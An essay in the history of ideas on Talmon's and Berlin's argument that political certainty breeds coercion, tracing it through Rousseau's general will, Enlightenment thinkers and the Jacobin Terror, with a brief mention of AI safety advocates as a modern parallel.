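# Utopian certainty, totalitarian democracy and the belief that only we can save the world

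## What does it mean to say that certainty of being right leads to coercion?

Some political thinkers have argued that people who are certain they know how to free or save humanity are liable to force others to go along with them. Two historians of ideas, Jacob Talmon and Isaiah Berlin, made the best-known version of this argument in the 1950s, when they were trying to understand how modern dictatorships could promise freedom and happiness and then kill so many people. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin (1969) described coercion as deliberate interference by other people with something a person could otherwise do. By this definition, a man is coerced if someone holds him down, but not if he is unable to jump ten feet into the air.

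People who coerce others may mean well. Berlin thought the massacres of the twentieth century were caused by an idea, monism, though he granted that fear, greed, tribal hatred and love of power had all played a part. Monism is the belief that all real questions of value have one true answer and that these answers fit together. In *A Message to the 21st Century* (2014), a reprint of a short credo he wrote in 1994, Berlin described how this belief might lead someone to massacre. A person who truly believes that a perfect society is within reach will think no sacrifice too great for it. He thinks that only stupid or malevolent people could object once they have heard the case. So he tries to persuade them; if that fails, he passes laws to restrain them; if the laws fail, he uses force, and in the end, "if necessary, terror, slaughter". Berlin thought Lenin had reasoned in this way.

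A person can move from certainty to coercion without enjoying cruelty or even noticing that he has changed his mind about anything. In *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy*, first published in 1952, Talmon (1955) asked whether revolutionaries whose deeds in power contradict their words are hypocrites or victims of an intellectual delusion. He set aside the general problem of power to study what such people believed they were doing.

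### The argument in five steps

Neither man numbered his steps. The following version is a reconstruction from what both of them wrote, put in the words of someone who accepts it:

1. One end, or one danger, outranks everything else.
2. We know this for certain.
3. Only we see it, or only we can act on it.
4. Those who object are mistaken or corrupt, so their refusal does not count.
5. We may therefore coerce them, for now.

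Most of this is nearly explicit in the texts. The certainty is what Talmon called the assumption of "a sole and exclusive truth in politics". Berlin described both the claim to special insight and the contempt for objectors that tends to come with it in hurried notes he wrote in 1981 for a friend's lecture. He wrote that few things had done more harm than the belief by a person or group that they alone possess the truth, and that those who differ are "not merely mistaken, but wicked or mad".

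Talmon explained more exactly how a believer comes to disregard a refusal. The believer thinks about people as they were meant to be, and as they would be under the right conditions. If actual people fall short, he can ignore or intimidate them without feeling that he has gone against the will of the people. The same thinking explains the words "for now". The believer expects that once conditions are right, everyone will want to do what duty requires, and force will disappear. Talmon remarked that the practical question was whether it would disappear because everybody had learned to agree or because no opponents were left.

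Talmon and Berlin had a perfect society in mind. The list's words "or one danger" extend their argument to people who only want to stop a disaster.

AI safety actors are a present-day example of people with that kind of aim. They are the researchers, companies, campaigners and funders whose stated purpose is to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them fear that developers will build systems more capable than any human, that these systems will pursue goals nobody intended, and that nobody will be able to stop them. They call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They disagree widely about how likely it is and what to do about it. Some build advanced AI in the hope of making it safe, while others campaign to stop its development.

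### Where a person can stop

A person can take one step towards coercion without taking the next, as a domestic example shows. A woman in a block of flats smells gas late at night. Almost everyone would agree that an explosion would be the worst thing that could happen that evening, but she may still doubt that the smell is gas, since it could be the drains. Even if she is certain, she can ring the gas company, whose engineer has a meter, and then she is no longer the only person in a position to know. Suppose the phone is dead and the neighbours all have colds and can't smell anything, so that for the moment it is up to her. She knocks on the door across the landing, and the old man there refuses to come out. She can think he is wrong and still listen to him, because he may know something about the smell that she does not. Even if she decides he is being stubborn, she may not feel entitled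 to break down his door and drag him downstairs.

Or she drags him. If there is gas, she may well be right to, and Berlin would not have denied it. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* he accepted that it is at times justifiable to coerce people for a goal, such as justice or public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were better informed. But he complained that this makes it very easy to see oneself as coercing others for their own good. He objected much more fiercely to a further claim, which in this case would be that the old man, deep down, had wanted to be dragged.

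So a person can take all five steps and be right. The woman's circumstances do most to protect the old man. An engineer will come in the morning, everyone will then know whether there was a leak, and the old man can go home or see a lawyer. But a government that has promised a perfect society can postpone any such check on whether it was right for as long as it likes.

Real people have also stopped partway along the path from certainty to coercion. John Stuart Mill, the Victorian liberal philosopher, was willing to suppose that a man was making a mistake about his own life and had ignored good advice. But in a passage that Berlin quotes, Mill still thought that letting others constrain the man for his own good would be a far greater evil than the mistake.

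Talmon noted that the radical Christian sects of the Middle Ages and the Reformation had no doubt that God had shown them how to live, yet with few exceptions they were unwilling to impose their way of life by force. He singled out Calvin's Geneva and the Anabaptist regime in Münster as exceptions. The sects usually ended by withdrawing into communities that people joined voluntarily. In Talmon's view, their religion restrained them. They answered to God rather than to human reason, and they expected a final judgment in eternity, so they had less need than modern revolutionaries to settle everything on earth.

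Berlin wrote that the search for a single overarching ideal "invariably leads to coercion", but "invariably" is too strong if the sects are a fair example. A more modest reading of the thesis seems easier to defend. Certainty can take away two of the ordinary reasons for not hurting people, the thought that one may be wrong and the thought that the other person's "no" deserves some weight. It need not also give anyone a motive to hurt them. Berlin came near to this reading in the 1981 notes, where he wrote that a happy sense of one's own infallibility lets one destroy others with "a quiet conscience".

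On this reading, the thesis describes a tendency, and only evidence about how people behave can show how strong that tendency is. It also differs from moral licensing, a proposed psychological effect in which having done good makes a person more willing to do wrong afterwards. The Jacobin or Bolshevik in Talmon's account thought he was still doing good, not that he had earned the right to do wrong.

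### Talmon, Berlin and the Cold War

Jacob Talmon (1916–1980) was born Ya'akov Leib Fleischer and grew up in a traditional Jewish family in Rypin, a Polish border town. Late in life he remembered the Jews there as caught between "two Messianic flames", world revolution from Moscow and the myth of the nation from Jerusalem. Dubnov (2008) recounts in *Priest or Jester?* that Talmon left for Palestine in 1934 to study history and moved to Paris in 1939 to begin a doctorate. In the autumn of 1940 he escaped from occupied France to London, where he witnessed the Blitz and came to admire the British liberal tradition. He later claimed that his main idea came to him in 1937–38, when he was a student reading about the French Revolution during the Moscow trials, in which Stalin's courts condemned old Bolsheviks as traitors. He said he was struck then by the resemblance between the Bolsheviks and the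 Jacobins, the party of Robespierre. The historian Malachi Hacohen doubts this account and thinks the theory more likely dates from after the war. If Hacohen is right, the arguments of the early Cold War shaped the theory more than the shock of the purges did.

Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997) was from Riga, then in the Russian Empire. His family moved to Petrograd, the imperial capital, in 1917 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Isaiah Berlin*) or 1916 (Wolfson College, Oxford, *The Influence of Russia and 1917*), and he was there for both revolutions of 1917. On the day the first one began, he was walking with his governess when he saw a group of men dragging away another man, who was white-faced and struggling. He later learned that the man was a policeman, and assumed the crowd had meant to lynch him. Berlin was seven, and the sight left him with a lasting horror of political violence. The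 family reached Britain in 1921, and he made his career at Oxford. In 1941 the Nazis and their local helpers murdered relatives of his who had stayed in Riga. On a visit to the Soviet Union in 1945–46, he met the persecuted poets Anna Akhmatova and Boris Pasternak, and he came home more firmly opposed to communism.

The two became friends in 1947, and in the preface to *The Origins* Talmon thanked Berlin, among others, for discussing the book with him. They were joining a debate about totalitarianism that already had many contributors. Italian fascists had popularised the word "totalitarianism" in the 1920s and 1930s, and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Totalitarianism*, other writers gradually extended it to Stalin's Soviet Union. Many of the leading contributors to the debate were European Jewish refugees. The philosopher Karl Popper had published *The Open Society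 and Its Enemies* during the war to help the fight against fascism, and readers later found it easy to use against the Soviet Union.

Both Talmon and Berlin wrote with that second fight in mind. Talmon presented the previous 150 years as something like a long preparation for a collision between two kinds of democracy, and Berlin told his Oxford audience in 1958 that the greatest issue of their world was an open war between two systems of ideas about obedience and coercion. Liberals faced the same question at home. In 1953, the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued for restrictions on the Communist Party, on the ground that a democracy may protect itself from conspirators, and critics accused him of McCarthyism.

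Talmon's Cold War purpose probably affected which dangers he chose to study, though such a purpose does not make an argument false. Dubnov points out that Talmon's earlier books dealt mainly with the dangers of left-wing utopias, and that he confronted Nazism and the Holocaust only in his last one. But Talmon, a committed Zionist, also criticized his own side. In 1961 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister, told a group of professors that he, unlike Talmon, believed in messianism and in the Jews as a chosen people. Talmon replied that intellectuals were there to give warning and not to play in the band while the people marched.

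### Liberal and totalitarian democracy

Talmon's central distinction is between liberal democracy and what he called totalitarian democracy, which claims to express the people's true will and therefore allows no legitimate opposition. He insisted that both grew out of the same eighteenth-century ideas and value liberty, but differ in their view of what politics is.

According to Talmon, liberals treat politics as trial and error. They see institutions as devices that people made and can change, and they think much of life lies outside politics. They may hope for a harmonious society one day, but they have no precise picture of it and regard using force to bring it about as an evil. Totalitarian democrats believe there is one true scheme for society, complete and harmonious, and that humanity is bound to reach it. For them, politics is the art of applying that scheme, and because every human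 thought and action has some bearing on it, nothing is private. They also believe the perfect order is close and requires immediate action, an expectation Talmon called political messianism.

The difference would show most clearly after a lost vote. A liberal politician can suppose that he or the voters got it wrong, and try again at the next election. A politician who believes that his programme simply is what the people want can explain the defeat only as the result of ignorance or a plot.

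Talmon kept fascism and Nazism out of this category. He argued that totalitarians of the Right start from the state, the nation or the race and consider human beings weak and corrupt, so they see force as a permanent necessity. Those of the Left consider human beings good and perfectible, and believe they are using force only to speed their progress. If that is correct, only the Left promises that coercion is temporary, and the five steps describe Lenin much better than Hitler. Berlin did not make this distinction. In his 1981 notes, he listed Hitler with Lenin and Stalin among those who sincerely believed that one goal was worth any amount of suffering.

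Irving Kristol objected to the label "totalitarian democracy" when he reviewed Talmon's book in Commentary (*Two Varieties of Democracy*, 1952). He complained that Talmon had fallen for the myth he meant to expose. Communists sincerely called their regimes people's democracies, but Kristol saw no reason to believe them. He also pointed out that Talmon wrote of a dictatorship resting on popular enthusiasm after himself describing how the elections of 1793 were rigged. Kristol was surely right that a regime's account of its own popularity is poor evidence. But the five steps require rulers to believe they know what the people really want, whether or not the people support them, and a ruler who believes this can rig an election and still think of himself as a democrat.

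A second, deeper objection came from the political theorist George Sabine. He agreed with Talmon that there were two democratic traditions but, as Dubnov reports, was uneasy with explaining the power of totalitarian regimes by abstract ideas alone. Talmon replied to such critics that an all-embracing faith becomes a force in history once it exists, whatever economic or other conditions helped to form it. He believed the decisive idea in the totalitarian democrats' faith was the general will, Jean-Jacques Rousseau's term for what citizens will when they aim at the common good.

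## How did Talmon get from Rousseau's general will to forced freedom?

Talmon thought totalitarian democracy came from two ideas that French writers combined in the second half of the eighteenth century. One was that nature contains a single correct pattern for society, which reason can discover. The other was Rousseau's idea that a people is free when it obeys only its own will. Someone who holds just the first idea might hand power to a wise king, while someone who holds just the second has to accept whatever the people decide. Someone who holds both has to believe that the people's will, when it is really theirs, agrees with the correct pattern.

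### The natural order

Talmon began with Morelly, an obscure writer who published the *Code de la nature* in 1755. Morelly held that the rules of natural morality were the same for every nation and as self-evident as mathematics, and he saw all of human history as a tangle of errors. He wanted to find a situation in which it would be almost impossible for anyone to be wicked. He pictured society as a marvellous automatic machine whose parts nature had already cut to fit. Talmon considered the book soulless and badly written, but thought it stated crudely what more gifted writers also believed. Condorcet, a mathematician and philosopher, wrote in 1793, while hiding from the Revolution, that morals and politics could now be almost as certain as the natural sciences.

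Talmon called the natural order a postulate because its believers started from it and no argument could prove or disprove it. Believing in such an order does not by itself justify force. Whether belief leads to force depends more on what the believer proposes to do about people who do not fit the pattern, and on this question Talmon turned to Claude-Adrien Helvétius and the Baron d'Holbach.

Helvétius argued in *De l'esprit* (1758) that people always follow their own interest, and that the legislator's whole art is to arrange matters so that self-love makes them treat one another justly. He also denied that people are born with different abilities. He thought that if all children had the same education and the same impressions, their talents would be nearly equal, and a state could rear geniuses according to plan. D'Holbach's *The System of Nature* (1770) gives the plainest statement of the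 physical theory behind this optimism, describing man as "a being purely physical" who can never depart from the line that nature lays down for him. Both men thought that in a properly balanced society whatever was true would also be useful and whatever was useful would be virtuous, so only fools would be vicious.

The legislator therefore has to study human nature and then design the laws, the schools and even the religion that will bring people into line with it. Helvétius wanted ministers to hold spiritual as well as temporal power, so that religious duties would never clash with patriotic ones. Talmon noted that Helvétius, Holbach and Morelly all treated error as an accident, the result of a bad education or the influence of vested interests. On this view, an objection gives the legislator no reason to doubt his plan, though it might show that the schools need improving.

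It would be unfair to portray either man as an authoritarian. They were attacking a Church and a monarchy that persecuted writers, and the Paris hangman burned *De l'esprit* in 1759. Using laws to steer self-interest isn't sinister either, and a tax on cigarettes works the same way. Talmon worried that they thought the process could be completed. They treated human nature, which he considered stubborn and unpredictable, as a guarantee that everyone would one day agree.

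Most of these writers hesitated to apply their principles to property. They promised a rational and harmonious society but left its economic life to greed and chance, which Talmon thought a grave inconsistency. Morelly avoided it by abolishing private property in his model laws, except for what a person needs for daily use. Under these laws, every citizen works for the public and is supported by it. Anyone who plots to bring private property back is to be locked for life in a cave next to the cemetery, as a raving madman and an enemy of humanity.

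The abbé Gabriel Bonnot de Mably also blamed property for most human vice, and he believed that politics could become an exact science once somebody had studied the passions thoroughly. But he had a lower opinion of people than Morelly did and doubted that they could return to common ownership, so he recommended limits on wealth and laws against luxury instead. He wanted citizens to live in constant fear of God, in case they evaded the magistrate, and he would have banned atheists and even deists. Morelly and Mably made equality part of the natural order, so a man who refused to give up his land was now resisting nature as well as his neighbours.

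### What Rousseau argued

In the opening sentence of *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau proposed to look for a legitimate form of government with "men being taken as they are and laws as they might be", rather than beginning from the order of the universe. Talmon's summary of totalitarian democracy is nearly the opposite, since it takes men as they were meant to be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jean Jacques Rousseau*, his dominant concern was how to preserve freedom in a world where people depend on one another more and more. Rousseau set out to find an association that would protect each member with the strength of all, while each "may still obey himself alone".

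Rousseau's solution starts with each person giving himself and all his rights to the whole community, a clause that has alarmed readers ever since. He reasons that if everybody gives up everything, the terms are the same for all, so nobody has an interest in making them harsh. Nobody keeps a privilege to use against the others or becomes the servant of any particular person.

The community can now have its own will, the general will. Rousseau distinguished it from the will of all, which is the sum of what people privately want. He wrote that the general will is what remains of those private wants after the pluses and minuses cancel one another. Suppose a village is planning a road. The miller wants it to pass the mill and the smith wants it to pass the forge, so these wishes cancel out. The wish that remains is the one everyone shares, for a road that doesn't flood.

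Factions distort the calculation of the general will. When citizens vote with their faction, there are only as many independent opinions as there are factions, and if one is big enough, its private interest wins. Rousseau preferred to have no factions, but if there had to be any, he wanted as many as possible, with none much stronger than the rest.

Rousseau thought the general will was always right, but he did not think the people always saw what it required. He therefore introduced the Legislator, a founder of extraordinary wisdom who drafts a new people's laws. The Legislator must feel capable of changing human nature by turning self-sufficient individuals into parts of a larger whole. But he has no power to command, and the people must vote on his proposals. Rousseau noted with approval that Lycurgus gave up his throne before he gave Sparta its laws. Since the Legislator may not use force,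 and ordinary people cannot yet follow his reasons, he claims that the laws come from the gods.

The finished state also needs a civil religion, whose few simple articles are that God exists, that the just will be happy in a life to come and the wicked punished, that the social contract and the laws are sacred, and that intolerance is forbidden. The state may banish anyone who does not believe them. If someone publicly accepts them and then behaves as if he did not believe them, the penalty is death. Talmon overstated this when he wrote that Rousseau demanded death for unbelief itself.

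In the most notorious sentence of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau writes that the whole body will compel anyone who refuses to obey the general will, which means that "he will be forced to be free". He had in mind someone who wants the rights of a citizen without the duties. A rich farmer, for example, might refuse to pay the tax that supports the village court. If he gets away with it, others will stop paying too, and before long everyone will depend on the goodwill of whoever has the most farmhands. Rousseau explains the phrase by saying that obedience to the law protects each citizen against personal dependence. On this reading, the farmer is forced to keep up the arrangement that stops him from becoming somebody's servant. This is a sensible argument about taxes, though Rousseau's wording is remarkably provocative.

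### A vote about cows

The trouble is easier to see in an imaginary vote. A village has 101 voters and a common pasture that is wearing thin. Somebody proposes that no household may graze more than five cows, and the motion passes by 70 votes to 31.

For Rousseau, the assembly has to judge whether a proposal agrees with the general will, which is the will of every member, including those who vote no. This is not exactly the same as asking whether members like the proposal. Rousseau therefore held that the 31 had learned they were mistaken about what they themselves willed as citizens, where most people would say that they didn't get what they wanted. If they had won, they would have got the opposite of what they willed, and would not have been free.

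For some of the 31 this is less outrageous than it sounds. One of them owns nine cows and voted no in order to keep them. That wasn't the question he was asked, and if pressed he would probably admit that a bare pasture is bad for the village. But another owns two cows and honestly believes that the pasture can feed more. All he has learned from the vote is that 70 neighbours disagree with him, so why should he conclude that he was wrong?

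Some modern readers answer with a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, seven years after Rousseau's death. If each of the 101 voters judges independently and has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, so the man with two cows has good reason to think again. The theorem also makes sense of Rousseau's dislike of factions. If the same voters split into three parties of roughly equal size, each voting as its leader judges, the village has in effect only three voters, and the chance that the majority is right falls to about 65 per cent. But if each independent voter has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 101 will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Even when the majority is 98 per cent likely to be right, losing the vote does not prove that a man was wrong, though Rousseau thought it did.

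Rousseau added, however, that a vote reveals the general will only as long as the majority still has the qualities of the general will, by which he meant roughly that most citizens are still asking what is good for everyone. Once they stop, he said, there is no liberty left whichever side one takes. He did not say who should judge whether they had stopped.

In the reverse case, the motion fails, 31 to 70. The village schoolmaster, who led the 31, is certain that the pasture will be bare in two years. He rightly assumes that the villagers want grass for their cows. He believes they would have voted for the limit if they had understood grazing and the cattle dealers had not been buying them drinks. He concludes that they really want the limit and that the vote was a mistake. That night he and the constable drive the extra cows off the common, and in the morning he tells the owners that they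 are still governing themselves.

Talmon thought that totalitarian democracy rested on counting people as they would be under proper conditions and ignoring them as they are. He thought Rousseau's theory invited this because the general will was "in the last resort a Cartesian truth", something that any clear mind is bound to recognise. If the general will is like the answer to a sum, someone who has worked it out correctly knows what the people will before they do, and has no need to ask them. In their *Editors' Introduction* to a volume on the general will, James Farr and David Lay Williams quote Talmon's conclusion that Rousseau gave rise to totalitarian democracy by combining this concept with popular sovereignty. The combination matters because it lets a ruler override the people in the name of their own will, whereas a king would have had to admit that he was overruling them.

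### Would Rousseau have let the schoolmaster do it?

A self-appointed vanguard can quote Rousseau to argue that the people's judgment is not always enlightened, or that the majority has lost the qualities of the general will. But nothing in *The Social Contract* allows it to act on that argument. Rousseau insisted that sovereignty cannot be represented. Deputies may carry out the people's business, but they cannot will on the people's behalf, and presumably neither can a vanguard. Rousseau even denied that Britain was free. UnHerd's *The prophet of national populism* (2019) recounts his claim that the English were free only while they were electing members of parliament, and slaves as soon as they had done so.

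Talmon also feared the assembly. He wrote of a permanently assembled people, "vibrating with one collective emotion", whose pressure would in time overwhelm private life. That fear is reasonable, but it concerns conformity among people who actually vote, so it is not evidence that Rousseau would have let anyone overrule them.

Rousseau also limits the general will to making general laws. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* (2022) sets out three requirements: every citizen gives his own opinion in an assembly that excludes nobody, the assembly considers only matters that affect everyone, and the resulting law applies to all and aims at a common good. The assembly could create a punishment for theft but could not condemn a particular man as a thief by law. This rules out a good deal of what revolutionary governments have done to people they disliked. It protects minorities less well against laws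 that name nobody, such as a ban on the Catholic mass, which applies to everyone but in practice restricts only Catholics.

Rousseau's limits on sovereignty have a similar weakness. He first said that each person surrenders everything, but later explained that each gives up only as much power, goods and liberty as the community needs, and that the sovereign may not burden people uselessly. In the same passage he made the sovereign the sole judge of what the community needs. He assumed that people won't impose a burden without good reason if they must bear it themselves. This works tolerably for taxes but badly whenever the majority would not feel the burden, as with the mass.

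Rousseau's defenders also point out that he was not a revolutionary. Brooke (2017), in *Isaiah Berlin and the Origins of the 'Totalitarian' Rousseau*, notes that he thought Europe was heading for an age of violent revolutions and expected no good to come of them. Qvortrup (2003), in *The political philosophy of Jean-Jacques Rousseau*, also treats him as an opponent of revolutionary change and rejects the idea that he was a forerunner of totalitarianism. This is good evidence about what Rousseau wanted but weaker evidence against Talmon, who was tracing what became of an idea, since Robespierre could admire Rousseau's book without sharing his fear of revolution.

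### Who agreed with Talmon?

Others had read Rousseau as a totalitarian thinker before Talmon. The sociologist Robert Nisbet argued for this reading in 1943, and two years later Bertrand Russell remarked that Hitler was "an outcome of Rousseau". Popper called Rousseau one of the most pernicious influences in the history of social philosophy. When *The Origins* appeared, Russell (1952) reviewed it warmly in *The Observer*. But Kateb (1961), in *Aspects of Rousseau's Political Thought*, called the totalitarian reading slander and held Talmon primarily responsible for making it fashionable.

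Salvat argues in *From Literature to Politics* that the totalitarian interpretations of Rousseau came essentially from his literary and autobiographical writings, so some of the hostility to Rousseau may have had little to do with political theory. Talmon's chapter on Rousseau fits this suggestion, since it opens with Rousseau's psychology before it gets to the general will.

Berlin was as hard on Rousseau as anyone in public, but he had doubts in private. On 30 December 1952 he wrote Talmon a letter, which Brooke prints at length, asking why the two of them considered Rousseau "the father of Totalitarianism in a sense". He went through Rousseau's argument and kept finding it reasonable. Rousseau held that citizens should set aside selfish and sectional interests, that everyone in the assembly may speak, and that suppressing anyone breaks the contract. Once the assembly has decided, the losers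 must go along. Berlin supposed that this was the ordinary practice of all democratic assemblies, from Quaker meetings to Lenin's Politburo. "What then do we complain of?" he asked, and he suggested two things. First, Rousseau believed that political questions have objectively true answers and that his method was guaranteed to find them, so anyone who acted against such an answer was wrong or even mad. Second, Rousseau got carried away by the metaphor of the community as a single body with a common self. Berlin wasn't sure whether that was all, and complained that "the muddle is so great". Talmon said he would write back about Rousseau, but no such letter is among Berlin's papers.

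Brooke harshly criticizes what Berlin did with the doubts. He thinks Berlin never treated Rousseau's arguments patiently, and that Berlin's uses of "forced to be free" have nothing to do with Rousseau's point. Berlin used the phrase to illustrate his own argument about the "real self", a supposed inner self whose wishes can override what a person actually says.

Scholars still disagree about whether the general will exists apart from the vote. *Three General Wills in Rousseau* describes a formal reading, held in different versions by Roger Masters and Richard Tuck, in which a proper procedure is enough to produce the general will. On the transcendent reading, the assembly tries to match a standard outside itself. Talmon holds the transcendent reading, but so does David Lay Williams, who finds an eternal idea of justice in Rousseau. Believing that an assembly can get the answer wrong does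 not make someone a supporter of dictatorship, since most people who have lost an election also believe it.

The article also suggests that the Rousseau Talmon describes can be found in the *Discourse on Political Economy* (1755). There Rousseau wrote that leaders "need only be just" to be sure of following the general will. He considered an assembly rarely necessary under a well-meaning government, and he wanted the laws to make men what the state needed them to be. By 1762 he had changed his mind and held that the general will had to come from citizens who judged and voted for themselves.

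Talmon seems to have been right that Rousseau expected a vote to have a correct answer, told the losing side that it had mistaken its own will, and left almost no room for an organised opposition to keep disagreeing after the vote. *The Social Contract* also includes a Legislator who remakes human nature, but only the assembled citizens may announce what the general will is. Forced freedom in Talmon's sense therefore requires someone to keep Rousseau's belief in a correct answer while taking the decision away from the assembly.

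Rousseau's assembly of the people was easy to drop in revolutionary France, because some 28 million people could not meet in one place. By the end of 1792 a deputy named Salle, from the moderate Girondin group, was alarmed by colleagues who appealed to the nation's abstract will and spoke of man as if he were an angel. In a letter that Talmon quotes, Salle asked whether stripping man of what was human in him would not turn him into "a ferocious beast".

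## Did the Jacobins turn to terror because they were certain of their virtue?

Judges in Bordeaux sent Salle to the guillotine in June 1794, about eighteen months after he wrote that letter. By then the Jacobins governed France and were executing people in the name of virtue. Talmon thought the terror came largely from their commitment to their philosophy, while other historians attribute it to foreign invasion, civil war and a shortage of bread.

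### From the fall of the king to the fall of Robespierre

France went to war with Austria in April 1792 and was soon fighting Prussia too. On 10 August an armed crowd in Paris overthrew the king, Louis XVI. In early September, as the Prussians advanced, other crowds went into the city's prisons and killed between 1,100 and 1,300 people. A newly elected assembly, the Convention, declared France a republic later that month and sent Louis to the guillotine in January 1793.

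The Republic came close to collapse that year. In March the Vendée, a region of western France, rose in revolt, and in early April Dumouriez, the general commanding in Belgium, defected to the Austrians. The Convention set up a Revolutionary Tribunal and then a Committee of Public Safety, which gradually became the real government. On 2 June thousands of armed Parisians surrounded the Convention until it agreed to arrest the leading Girondins. This left the Girondins' opponents, most of them members of the Jacobin Club, in charge. By the summer Lyon, Marseille and other cities had joined what Paris called the federalist revolt.

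The Convention produced a very democratic constitution, which the voters approved, but never put it into effect. Robespierre joined the Committee in July 1793. His ally Louis-Antoine de Saint-Just, who was twenty-five, already sat on it. By the end of the year the Republic's armies had retaken Lyon and the port of Toulon and beaten the main Vendéan army. In the spring of 1794 the Committee destroyed two groups of fellow revolutionaries, one around the radical journalist Hébert and one around Danton, who wanted fewer executions. On 27 July the Convention ordered Robespierre's arrest, and he and Saint-Just were guillotined the next day.

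The name "the Terror" came mostly from later writers. Martin (2014), in *Dénombrer les victimes de la Terreur*, argues that the men who overthrew Robespierre invented it to justify their coup and to blame him for violence in which many of them had taken part. He denies that any "system" of terror existed. The name is still convenient, and most historians use it.

### What Robespierre and Saint-Just said

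Talmon called the Jacobin period an improvisation, so he did not think Robespierre came to power with a plan for dictatorship. He thought the Revolution had forced people who equated liberty with virtue to decide what to do when the two conflicted. The liberals among them drew back from using force, while the others became "a vanguard of the enlightened" and felt entitled to coerce anyone who refused to be free and virtuous.

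On 10 October 1793 Saint-Just persuaded the Convention to declare the government "revolutionary until the peace", which in practice shelved the new constitution. He told the deputies that they had to punish the indifferent as well as the traitors.

Robespierre supplied the theory on 25 December in his *Rapport sur les principes du gouvernement révolutionnaire*, which distinguished constitutional from revolutionary government. Constitutional government preserves an existing republic, and its main task is to protect individuals from the state. Revolutionary government, he argued, has to found the republic while factions are attacking it, so it needs looser rules and must move faster. It owes good citizens its full protection and the enemies of the people nothing but death. He compared the constitution to a ship that had not been built to stay in the yard for ever, but that only tyrants and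 their friends would want to launch in a storm.

In this speech, Robespierre put off the constitution because of war and plots, and did not say that the French were unfit for it. The idea that people must first be made fit for freedom is easier to find in Saint-Just's notes for a book on republican institutions. In *Da Rousseau a Robespierre*, a study of Talmon's view of the Jacobins, Muraca (2022) describes how Saint-Just hoped to root out the corruption that centuries of monarchy had left in people. His institutions would have covered schooling, family life, property and even friendship. From the age of twenty-one, every man was to declare his friends in the temple once a year.

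By February 1794 Robespierre had moved closer to this view. His speech on the 5th is the most famous defence of the Terror. Montesquieu, a political theorist of the previous generation, had taught that republics depend on virtue and despotisms on terror. Robespierre said that a popular government in a time of revolution needed both: "virtue without which terror is murderous, terror without which virtue is powerless." By virtue he meant love of one's country and a readiness to put the public interest before one's own. He described terror as merely prompt and inflexible justice, and therefore a product of virtue.

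In *On the Principles of Political Morality*, Robespierre also told the deputies that whatever corrupts people is counter-revolutionary. He still promised the peaceful rule of constitutional law once the war of liberty against tyranny was over. But if corruption counts as an act of war, it is hard to see when the war could end. France could make peace with Austria by treaty, but it had no such way to end a conflict with selfish Frenchmen.

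### How disagreement became evidence of guilt

In Talmon's account, as Muraca summarises it, Robespierre and Saint-Just respected the right to oppose an oppressor but thought it absurd to claim the same right against a government that had given the people back their liberty. In their view, anyone who went on resisting such a government had to be sick, corrupt or part of a plot.

In his December speech, Robespierre told the Convention that the foreign powers had set up a secret government inside France, with its own committees, treasury and agents. He said these agents called the deputies prudent when they were weak, and weak when they were prudent. The agents encouraged both moderation and wild excess, he claimed, because either would ruin the Republic.

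In January 1794, a deputy who thought there had been enough executions could fall under suspicion whatever he did. If he said so, he could be accused of asking for what the foreign agents wanted. If he was frightened and called for more executions instead, he could be accused of being one of the agents who pushed patriots to extremes. If he kept quiet, he could be accused of indifference, which Saint-Just had already told the Convention to punish. The Committee executed Hébert's group that March for going too far and Danton's in April for not going far enough.

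Robespierre saw some of the danger. In the same speech he said that patriots sometimes made mistakes in good faith and that the government should protect them. He warned that revolutionary government would become a violent poison if it fell into impure hands. He then asked who was to tell an honest mistake from a treacherous one. He answered that love of country and of truth would do it, but this helps only if one already knows who loves the country.

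### The law of 22 Prairial

The Convention passed its harshest law on 10 June 1794, or 22 Prairial in the Revolution's new calendar. CHNM's *The Law of 22 Prairial Year II (10 June 1794)* makes death the only penalty the Revolutionary Tribunal could impose and lists the enemies of the people it was to punish. Some had done things that most wartime governments would punish, such as betraying an army or obstructing its supplies. Others had "sought to inspire discouragement", spread false news, misled opinion or depraved morals.

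The law also removed most of what a defendant could use to defend himself. The court could convict on any evidence, "material or moral", that would satisfy a reasonable person, and once it had such evidence it did not have to hear witnesses. Jurors were to follow their consciences, enlightened by love of country. The strangest clause gave patriotic jurors as defenders to patriots who had been slandered, but gave conspirators no defenders. The drafters wrote as if everyone would know before the trial whether the defendant was a patriot or a conspirator, which is what a trial is meant to find out.

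Martin (2017), in *La Terreur*, reports that about 1,400 people were guillotined in Paris between mid-June and Robespierre's fall six and a half weeks later, though counts vary. He also cites the historian Julia Douthwaite, who used newspaper reports to count 377 people condemned in Paris from November to March and 2,229 from April to July. Part of that increase came from trials moved from elsewhere, because in the spring the government had ordered that people accused of conspiracy anywhere in France be tried in Paris.

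This law is the best evidence for Talmon's argument. As CHNM notes, the most immediate threats to the Republic had eased by June. The invaders were retreating and the great revolts were over, yet the Committee asked for more power to kill. If danger had caused the Terror, the Terror should have been winding down.

Historians have offered more practical explanations for the law of 22 Prairial. *Robespierre et la loi du 22 prairial*, an article by the Amis de Robespierre, a society devoted to defending his memory, lists several. The law may have been meant to speed up trials and so empty the overcrowded prisons, where people feared that inmates were plotting, or it may have been needed to carry out a plan to give suspects' property to poor patriots. The Committee also had recent reasons to be afraid. Less than three weeks earlier, a man had fired a pistol at one of its members, and a young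 woman had turned up at Robespierre's lodgings carrying two small knives. Georges Couthon, the ally of Robespierre who presented the law, thought that a revolution like theirs was nothing but a rapid succession of conspiracies, so a victory in Belgium would not have reassured him much.

### War, hunger and the Paris crowd

The case that circumstances drove the Terror begins with the crisis of summer 1793. *Liberty or Death* (McPhee, 2016) describes foreign troops on French soil in the south-west, south-east and north-east, an unchecked revolt in the Vendée, and major cities openly at war with the Convention. McPhee sees the Jacobins as a mixed group of republicans who used exceptional laws in extraordinary conditions, and he thinks the usual picture of a dictatorship of ideologues is a caricature. Albert Mathiez, an earlier historian who admired Robespierre, claimed that every country fighting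 foreign and civil wars at once has resorted to summary justice.

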